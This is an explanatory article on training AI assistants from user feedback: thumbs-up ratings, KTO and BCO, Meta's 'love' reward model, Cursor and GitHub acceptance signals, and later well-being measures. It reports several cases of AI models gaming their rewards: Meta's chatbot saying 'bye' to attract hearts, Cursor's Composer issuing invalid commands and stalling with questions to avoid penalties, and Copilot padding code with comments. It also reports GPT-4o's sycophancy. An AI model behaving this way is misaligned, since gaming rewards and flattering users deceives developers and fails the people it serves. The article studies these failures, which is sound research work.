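# Alternatives to thumbs-up feedback for training AI assistants: later outcomes, fuller judgments and written criteria

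## What a thumbs-up records and how it trains an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a user types "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which partly uses people's opinions of the model's replies.

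Most of those opinions are quick. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, or a paid rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one (a pairwise comparison). The person usually does this before anyone knows whether the reply helped.

### From verdicts to a trained assistant

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established for language models with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the raw model on many questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer. They then collect pairwise comparisons and use them to build a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model altered to read a prompt and a reply and output a single number that predicts how much people would like the reply. Finally, the assistant writes many replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement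 learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage because no team of people could read everything the assistant writes during training.

Comparisons are more practical for developers to collect than marks out of ten. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, explains that a consistent grading standard is hard to set across many people. One person may give a reply a seven and another may give it a nine, but both can say which of two replies they prefer.

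To get from choices to scores, reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and a high score alone does not mean that a reply is good.

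Developers train the reward model by correcting its predictions. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. If the model gave A a 73% probability and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

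A large gap therefore means that raters consistently choose the same way, not that they care a great deal. The gap is large if nearly everyone prefers the reply with tidier formatting, but close to zero if one reply contains a dangerous error and half the raters miss it and prefer that reply.

RLHF is now only one part of post-training. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook divides the field into instruction training, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Human feedback matters most where a program can't do this, as with tone, style, advice, and much of what people ask an assistant day to day.

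### Training on single thumbs

A thumbs-up does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, because it rates one reply and the formula needs two. This matters because comparisons are expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for comparison data as one of the smaller ones, while users give thumbs-up ratings for free.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, offered a way to train on single labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO needs no separate reward model. It gives each reply an implied reward, r: the logarithm of how probable the reply is under the assistant in training, divided by how probable it was before this stage began. If training has doubled a reply's probability, r is about 0.69. If nothing has changed, r is zero. The method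 then sets r against a reference point, z, and assigns the reply a value:

for a thumbs-up, w/(1 + exp(−β(r − z)))

for a thumbs-down, w/(1 + exp(−β(z − r)))

The developers choose the weight w separately for liked and disliked replies, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training raises the total value, which makes liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable. The reference point z, which in effect takes the place of the missing reply B, measures roughly how far the assistant has drifted overall from its starting point. The method estimates z by matching prompts with replies to other prompts, averaging the implied rewards of those mismatched pairs, and replacing any negative result with zero. If the assistant simply makes everything that resembles a liked reply more probable, z rises along with r and the value does not improve, so it has to learn what sets the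 liked reply apart.

In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains an assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. KTO also handled unbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the liked replies and gave the rest more weight, KTO still produced a better 7-billion-parameter model than DPO did from the full set. In another test they kept only one reply per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the resulting model's answer to a reference answer 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that KTO did no worse than DPO.

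Ethayarajh and colleagues made these labels by splitting existing comparisons, counting each winner as liked and each loser as disliked, rather than by collecting button presses from users. A human or AI rater had therefore judged every reply in the original data. The experiments show that single labels hold enough information to train on, but leave open whether labels from self-selected volunteers do.

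Because KTO's value function levels off at both ends, a reply whose implied reward is far from the reference point has almost no influence on training. This protects the assistant from mislabelled examples, but it can also discard examples that are hard and correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, especially when one kind far outnumbers the other, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

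Later work kept the idea and changed the reference point. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, showed why thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can work. Training a classifier to separate liked from disliked replies, with the implied reward as its score, also indirectly reduces the DPO loss. Their method, BCO, performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data. It also worked when the liked and disliked replies came from different distributions, which is closer to what a real product collects. BCO places the reference point midway between the average implied reward of the liked replies and that of the disliked ones. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, credit this choice with more stable training. They adapt the method to individual users by treating a person's own past writing as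 liked and other people's as disliked, and correcting for what the two have in common. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Lambert still lists single-label training among the alternatives that researchers have explored less thoroughly than comparisons.

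### What the button leaves out

A better algorithm can only use what the label contains, and a thumb contains very little.

A thumbs-down doesn't record the user's reason. A user who marks down a long answer about pension rules may have found it wrong, too long, cold in tone, or correct but unwelcome. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsatisfactory replies from a mainstream Chinese assistant into ten types of failure, the most common being wordiness, and a thumbs-down looks the same for all ten. Users seldom explain the reason themselves. In the interviews behind *Feedback by Design* (2026), several participants said they find it easier to write a new prompt than to explain what went wrong, and some stop giving feedback once the assistant has got basic things wrong more than twice.

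A thumbs-up also doesn't record how strongly the user felt. Google's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of its design guidebook for AI products, notes that one positive signal can mean anything from "this is OK" to "this is the best thing ever", and suggests that designers give such signals less influence on the model. Comparisons usually lose this information too. Some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one reply, but kept only which reply they preferred for training. For Llama 2, however, Meta required a wider gap between the two replies' scores when raters had reported a stronger preference.

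A thumb rating also doesn't record what the user compared the reply with, which might be a search engine, yesterday's answer, a friend who is a nurse, or very low expectations. A pairwise comparison does record the alternative, but it shows only that the chosen reply was judged better than the other one, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong.

A thumbs-up also can't reflect what happens after the user gives it. A reply about a visa application can look thorough when it is rated and turn out months later to have named the wrong form. By then the thumbs-up is already in the training data, and the ordinary process has no step for correcting it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) acknowledge that any rating based on perception can mislead, because a user may be pleased with an answer that is plausible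 but subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one they do not understand.

The largest omission is the people who never press a button. In the Google study, users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions, but users repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Some may have repeated a request for reasons other than dissatisfaction, but the difference is too large for the dislikes to be a full count of unhappy users. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that pressing the button does almost nothing to get the user's task done.

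Missing ratings matter more when some users are less likely to respond than others, and Microsoft's design guidance on feedback warns that users with moderate views may not respond at all. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, 900 good and 100 bad, and every user can tell the difference. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 8% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 9 approvals and 8 disapprovals. That is an approval rate of 53%, although 90% of the replies were good.

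Ratings can also make an assistant look better than it is. If 8% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users rate, an assistant that is right only half the time collects 40 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down over 1,000 answers, an approval rate of 89%. A developer who knew the two response rates could correct for this, but the ratings alone don't reveal them because users who don't rate leave no record of whether they were satisfied.

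As long as the two rates stay the same, a better version of the assistant still gets higher approval than a worse one. This ranking can fail when a new version changes who responds. If a warmer manner led 2% of satisfied users in the first example to press the button instead of 1%, there would be 18 thumbs up and 8 down. Approval would rise from 53% to 69%, even though no reply had become more accurate.

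The balance of positive and negative feedback from real users is less certain than how rarely they give any. In the developers' written messages at Google, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also finds positive feedback rare in public chat logs, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts it at 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied people often just end the conversation. These findings cover what people type, and people who press feedback buttons may behave differently. KTO's weights can correct for having too few thumbs up, but they cannot supply the opinions of people who gave no rating. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that developers may therefore fit an assistant to an unrepresentative group without noticing.

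### Proxy, overoptimisation and sycophancy

Developers want to know whether the assistant helped, but they use approval as a proxy because it is easy to measure. RLHF adds a second proxy by using a reward model's score in place of the rater's verdict. A proxy can work well as long as developers don't optimize for it very strongly.

Reinforcement learning can lead to overoptimisation, in which training continues to raise the proxy after the real goal has stalled or begun to fall. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2022 by splitting a set of comparisons in half and building a reward model from each half. They trained an assistant against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. Developers commonly limit the damage with a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting point,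 but the penalty does not make the proxy more accurate.

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. Training on approval naturally produces it because people tend to like being told they are right. Lambert traces it partly to preference data that overweights supportive or confident replies relative to accurate ones. The best-known case followed an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, when the model endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet.

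Developers can improve on thumbs-up feedback in two ways. The first is to ask for a rating after the user has acted on the reply, or to show a rater the likely consequences before asking. The rating can then reflect the reply's actual or likely consequences, but it may still be only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The second is to ask for more detail, such as reasons, separate ratings for separate qualities, or a check against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. This captures the rater's reasons and strength of feeling, but the rater may still be judging too early. Both methods miss users who don't volunteer feedback, unless the developer chooses whom to ask.

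## The case for keeping quick feedback and reading it better

Quick feedback has large gaps, but developers can still use it. Several research groups and companies prefer to keep it, choose the signal more carefully, and combine it with other signals that fill the gaps.

Quick feedback is attractive partly because users rate replies for free. Nearly every conversation also provides implicit feedback, which is whatever a user's behaviour or next message suggests about a reply. This feedback comes from people with real problems. A tenant asking about a tenancy dispute knows which details matter, while a paid rater may only be able to judge whether the answer reads well.

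Feedback from users also lets each of them judge by their own standard, whereas paid raters follow guidelines that a company has written. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that ordinary RLHF therefore optimises for preferences that researchers have defined, which often differ from what users want. Users also differ from each other. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* summarises the preferences of 5,000 users of WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 50% seemed to want expansive answers and 36% concise ones, so any single rule about length would go against the wishes of more than a third of them.

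### Meta's "love" reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta tried this in the Meta AI chatbot. They call the method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF).

They first looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, correlated with longer-term satisfaction, and clear in meaning. They chose the "love" reaction, a heart that users can add by pressing and holding a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, but Meta has enough users for that to be sufficient.

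To check the link with longer-term satisfaction, the researchers compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later, controlling for differences such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both react more and return more. Continued use also doesn't show that people benefited from the chatbot.

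The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. It is a version of Llama 3 8B trained on a million conversations, of which 100,000 had a heart. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that users liked but didn't react to. P[Love] therefore learned which replies get hearts, which is not quite the same as which replies are good. On later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

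Han and colleagues then checked whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They took ten past updates, had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared its average P[Love] score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on live users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a strong result, but ten updates is a small sample. Meta had also not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the result does not show that P[Love] would still predict hearts if a model were trained to raise its P[Love] score.

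Meta started from Llama 3 70B and used three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. One scored helpfulness and one scored safety, both based on the judgments of paid annotators, and the third was P[Love]. Meta trained three versions, all with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for P[Love]. It then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

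| Weight on love | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%, so only the larger gain is well established. The intervals for both gains are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

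The farewells are a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the developers wanted. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The version with the highest weight on love sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition at the 0.1 weight, but that version still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both love-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

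The chatbot changed mostly in manner. Its replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] did poorly at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues warn that on its own it would over-weight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". They recommend using it to screen new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

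### What users type next

A user's next message often explains their reaction to a reply, which a heart can't do. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) made an early attempt to collect such messages on a large scale. They hand-labelled 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chats with 25 models, and found feedback in roughly 30% of those they could use. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake (with or without correcting it), asked for something missing or, rarely, praised the reply.

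Mixtral, a language model, then searched the full dataset for the same five types of feedback. It extracted 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for every positive. Compared with the hand labels, only 43% of what it extracted was correct, and it found 58% of the feedback present.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on replies that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the result to the untrained model 77% of the time. But the untrained model had never learned to chat, so training on almost any conversations might have helped. When GPT-4 was the judge, the model trained on praised replies won 78% of comparisons and one trained on randomly chosen chats won 75%, so most of the improvement had little to do with feedback. Using KTO to add complaints as negative examples raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

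*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, gives some reasons this kind of feedback is so noisy. Users sometimes praise a model for doing something it should have refused, and prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Complaints are hard to use as well. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either with the complaint included or from the original request alone. They trained small models on each set of answers and tested them on two benchmarks.

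Training on answers to WildChat requests raised a Vicuna model's score on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, from 6.09 to 6.86 with the complaints and to 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, the model's score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints but rose to 28.0 without them. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that the model trained with the complaints had learned to guess at unstated wishes and so followed clear instructions less closely.

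This seems plausible, because a complaint often adds to the request. If a user asks for a graph and then asks for a label on the y-axis, the first graph may have been a good answer to the first message. A reward model given only the original request scored the complaint-guided answer above the one written from scratch in just 19% of the LMSYS cases.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, reports better results. About 27% of user messages in WildChat refine an earlier request or comment on the reply. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own replies using those messages, then used DPO to train it to prefer the revised reply to the original. Training also included a short summary of each user's long-term preferences, called a persona. For requests with no follow-up, they generated 64 replies, scored them with a reward model that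 could see the persona, and used the best and worst as a training pair.

In the main test, OpenAI's o3 compared Llama's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using conversations from 100 users. Llama won 32.5% of the time before training, 52.0% after training on the revised replies, and 51.3% after training with the persona-based scores. Ten human participants also preferred the two trained models to the original model, in 73% and 74% of comparisons.

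Training on replies rewritten without the users' follow-up messages brought the win rate to 46.3%, so more than two-thirds of the gain from revision did not depend on the follow-ups. Revision added 23.4 points on the user-based test when reward models were used to remove poor training examples, but only 2.5 points without that filtering. Separately, training on simulated users' complaints about mathematical mistakes raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, though this is weaker evidence about real users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* supports using follow-ups together with a conventional reward model much more than using them alone.

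More recent work has tried to reduce that dependence. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-ups, without preference pairs. A language model sorted WildChat messages by how satisfied the user seemed, and the researchers dropped the unclear ones. This left 186,000 examples on a four-level scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. Training Llama 3.1 8B with this reward model raised its average score across six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model, ArmoRM.

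A small number of labels had a large effect, though. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 such examples, about 0.3% of the total. The smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal 90% of the time with those corrections, but only 29% without them. However, the corrections also reduced how often it preferred a helpful answer when the request was harmless, from 97% to 72%.

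Researchers can disagree even about whether a user's response is positive or negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for clarification as mildly negative, because the reply left something out, while Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as positive, because the user is engaged. A question like "And does that apply in Scotland?" could fit either description.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Their method takes each word (or part of a word) in a reply and works out how probable the model finds it, first from the conversation so far and then with the user's next message added. The training signal for that word is:

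log[P(word, given the conversation and the next message)/P(word, given the conversation)]

Training reinforces a word in the assistant's reply if the user's next message makes that word more probable, and discourages it if the message makes it less probable. For example, if a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains, the extra words become less likely in future. If the user just changes the subject, the message barely changes the words' probabilities, so the model learns very little.

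The gains were modest. After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. With randomly chosen conversations it reached 50.7%, and its score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

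### Whether users accept the code

Developers can also look at what users do, but a user's inaction is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be happy with a reply and still not copy it, and that some replies are more likely than others to draw any reaction.

Code editors have less of this problem because they can record both what they showed and whether the user took it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on acceptances. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward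 for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and a few other things.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. A thumbs-up button would have had trouble detecting this improvement.

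In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can train a new version on users' responses about every five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

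The agent also learned to exploit two loopholes in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

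Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because a benchmark records a higher score while a person with work to do will object. This is partly right, but someone caught the second loophole by watching the editing rate. Signals that don't depend on users have loopholes too. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, some of them scored by automatic tests, and found unexpected reward hacking there too.

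GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many accepted characters the programmer keeps. Its newer model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version had learned to pad its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

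Coding suits this approach unusually well, because accepting a suggestion means putting it to use, and the editor can record whether it stays. But someone who asks about a rash or a visa may act on the answer without leaving any trace in the chat.

### Does mixing only hide the bias?

A sceptic could say that none of this removes the bias in quick feedback. If hearts reward cheerfulness over accuracy, giving them a small weight still makes the assistant slightly too cheerful, and a slight bias is harder to notice. Meta's results give this some support. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot had no obvious fault but asked far fewer follow-up questions.

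Those who favour mixing can reply that a developer can limit the damage from the bias, most simply by capping the weight on the love score. Suppose a developer adds up the love and helpfulness scores with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and a cheerful goodbye raises the love score by 2 but lowers the helpfulness score by 0.5. The total changes by 0.6 − 0.35, or +0.25, so training encourages the goodbye. If the developer caps the weight on love at 0.1 and leaves the weight on helpfulness at 0.7, the total changes by 0.2 − 0.35, or −0.15, so training discourages it.

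A cap doesn't always work, because a large enough gain in the love score can still outweigh a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, in which the love score counts only if the reply already scores high on helpfulness. A needless goodbye would then get no credit for the hearts it was likely to attract, though a goodbye at the natural end of a chat still could.

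Developers can also test each new version before release, using measures that aren't part of the reward. Cursor runs every new version of Composer through its own test suites and releases it only if the results are not significantly worse. GitHub runs the suggested code to see whether it works, has a separate language model score it, asks its own developers to try it, and then runs live tests. A friendly tone doesn't affect the result of a check on whether code runs or whether a medical fact is correct.

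This approach works well against biases that developers know about, but less well against those they don't. A release test detects only what someone thought to measure, and Han and colleagues found the change in tone partly by reading replies, which they say does not scale. The safeguards also weaken the claim that users alone decide what is good for them, because users influence the assistant only within limits that the developer sets. Meta's helpfulness and safety scores come from paid annotators, and companies choose the release tests and the caps.

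## The case for asking users again after they have acted

Hearts, complaints and accepted code can't show how things turned out for someone who asked whether to leave a job or how to make up with a sister. The results may take weeks to appear, so the obvious remedy is to ask the user again later.

### An opt-in mode for life advice

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an opinion paper for a major machine-learning conference, argue that assistants giving life advice should be judged by what happens after the conversation ends. They concede that optimising for immediate preference is still reasonable in coding, summarising and retrieving information, where the user can usually see at once whether the reply worked. This is a little generous, since code can run today and fail next month, but these tasks do differ from life advice.

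When people ask about relationships, hard decisions or long-term goals, the answer they want is often different from the one that would help them. People trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things, but training on approval can reward an assistant for not saying them. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" is harmless the first time, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, even though each reply might earn a thumbs-up.

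Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that is trained and evaluated for long-term well-being and that users can choose. Users would also choose the assistant's role: a concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues intend these choices to guard against paternalism, but accept that defaults and labels can still steer people.

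A company might object that it can get the same result by changing the interface instead of the training, for instance by adding a menu of personalities. This would be quicker to do and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features help but will keep conflicting with a model trained to win approval, and that further optimisation may gradually undo them. They give no experimental evidence for this prediction.

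For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o without retraining it. Their checks confirmed that all three behaved as intended, so changes outside training can alter a model's behavior substantially, at least in conversations of up to 20 turns. But the neutral version needed a second pass to remove leftover validation from its replies, which is the sort of conflict Anderson and colleagues predict.

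The same researchers then had 500 people chat briefly with each version, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough alone. That supports changing how models are trained, but it also suggests that most people might never switch on an opt-in mode. But participants had only three turns with each version and didn't know what they were choosing between. Someone who reads a description of a coach and thinks about their goals may choose differently. Even in the blind test, almost half preferred one of the other two versions, so a well-being mode would probably have plenty of users.

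### What a follow-up could measure

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users optional follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them later only if the measures proved valid. Training on the answers raises additional problems. Developers would also have to decide what to ask.

The simplest option is to ask users to rate the same reply again once they know more. But people who act on advice may rate it highly whether or not it helped. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants rated the advice's effect on how they felt, on a five-point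 scale. Those who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher than those who had not. The gap was the same in the hobbies group, and at that point the personal-advice and hobbies groups did not differ in well-being. A developer who saw only the ratings from the personal-advice group could easily have concluded that the advice had helped.

It is also hard to know who acted. In the same trial, 75.6% of the people who discussed a personal topic said they had followed the advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. Direct measures of behaviour can give a different impression from people's own reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than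 the human, but their decisions did not vary between the three groups.

A second possibility is to ask users about regret, which focuses on their decision rather than the reply. The Decision Regret Scale has five statements, including "It was the right decision" and "the choice did me a lot of harm". People rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and the answers convert to a score from 0 (no regret) to 100 (*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*). Researchers developed the scale for medical choices, but Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022) found that it also worked well for ordinary decisions among 2,534 Italian university students (*The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*).

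The main problem with measuring regret is that it depends partly on luck. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a typical experiment, people assess a doctor's decision to operate after learning either that the operation succeeded or that the patient died. Users could likewise blame an assistant for sensible advice about a job offer if the employer later went bankrupt. Some of this luck averages out across many users, but a recession would make much good career advice look bad at once. A regret score taken after two weeks may also be too low, because *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who had made decisions for patients in intensive care, notes that regret grew over time in other research.

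Progress towards a stated goal is closer to what a human coach would look at. If a user wants to run 10 kilometres by June, the assistant can ask in May how far they have got. But good advice sometimes changes the goal. A runner with a stress fracture should stop, and this measure would count stopping as a failure. It would also favour an assistant that talked its users into easy goals.

A later test of skill or knowledge does not depend on the user's opinion. Anderson and colleagues include more accurate beliefs among the outcomes they care about, and note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation improved anyone's knowledge. A student who gets help with quadratic equations, for example, could try a new one a week later without the assistant. A student who was simply given the answer might have rated the help highly and still fail. These tests are less suitable when people want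 a job done without learning how to do it. Someone who asks for a letter in Portuguese may be well served and still know no Portuguese. Many personal decisions also have no correct answer to test.

The broadest measures cover a person's whole life. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, each rated from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35 (*Sedentary behavior, body image, physical activity enjoyment, and life satisfaction*). The longer PERMA Profiler has 23 questions scored from 0 to 10, 15 of which cover positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (*PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context*). *Psychometric properties of the PERMA Profiler for measuring wellbeing in Australian adults* cautions that well-being tools mostly rely on self-reports, which bring their own biases.

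Anderson and colleagues recommend both scales for evaluating models in studies. The scales are much less suitable for judging individual replies, because so much else affects the answers. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* reports on 4,999 people who completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale twice. The average was 27.0 both times, but individual scores rose and fell, and these changes were associated with changes in anxiety, optimism, mental health and social support. The published figures (a standard deviation of 5.2 and a correlation of 0.66 between the two scores) imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. A trial would therefore need roughly 1,150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point benefit from an assistant. Scores should vary less over a few weeks, so a short trial could be smaller, but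 it still couldn't identify which reply had helped.

### Why people come back

Retention, the share of users who return after a given period, is much easier to collect. The company already has the data, which cover people who would never answer a survey. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The same post says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Fewer return visits can also mean that it worked, since someone whose visa has been approved has no reason to ask about it again.

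People may also come back because they have grown dependent. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some got a relationship-seeking version, which was warm, expressed emotions and shared details about itself, while others got a colder one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. This is a good reason to ask again, since the first ratings overstated how much people would keep enjoying the warmth.

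Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more likely to want AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. The study set how often people talked to the AI, so it measured a motive for returning, not retention. But in retention figures, a user with that motive would look the same as a satisfied one.

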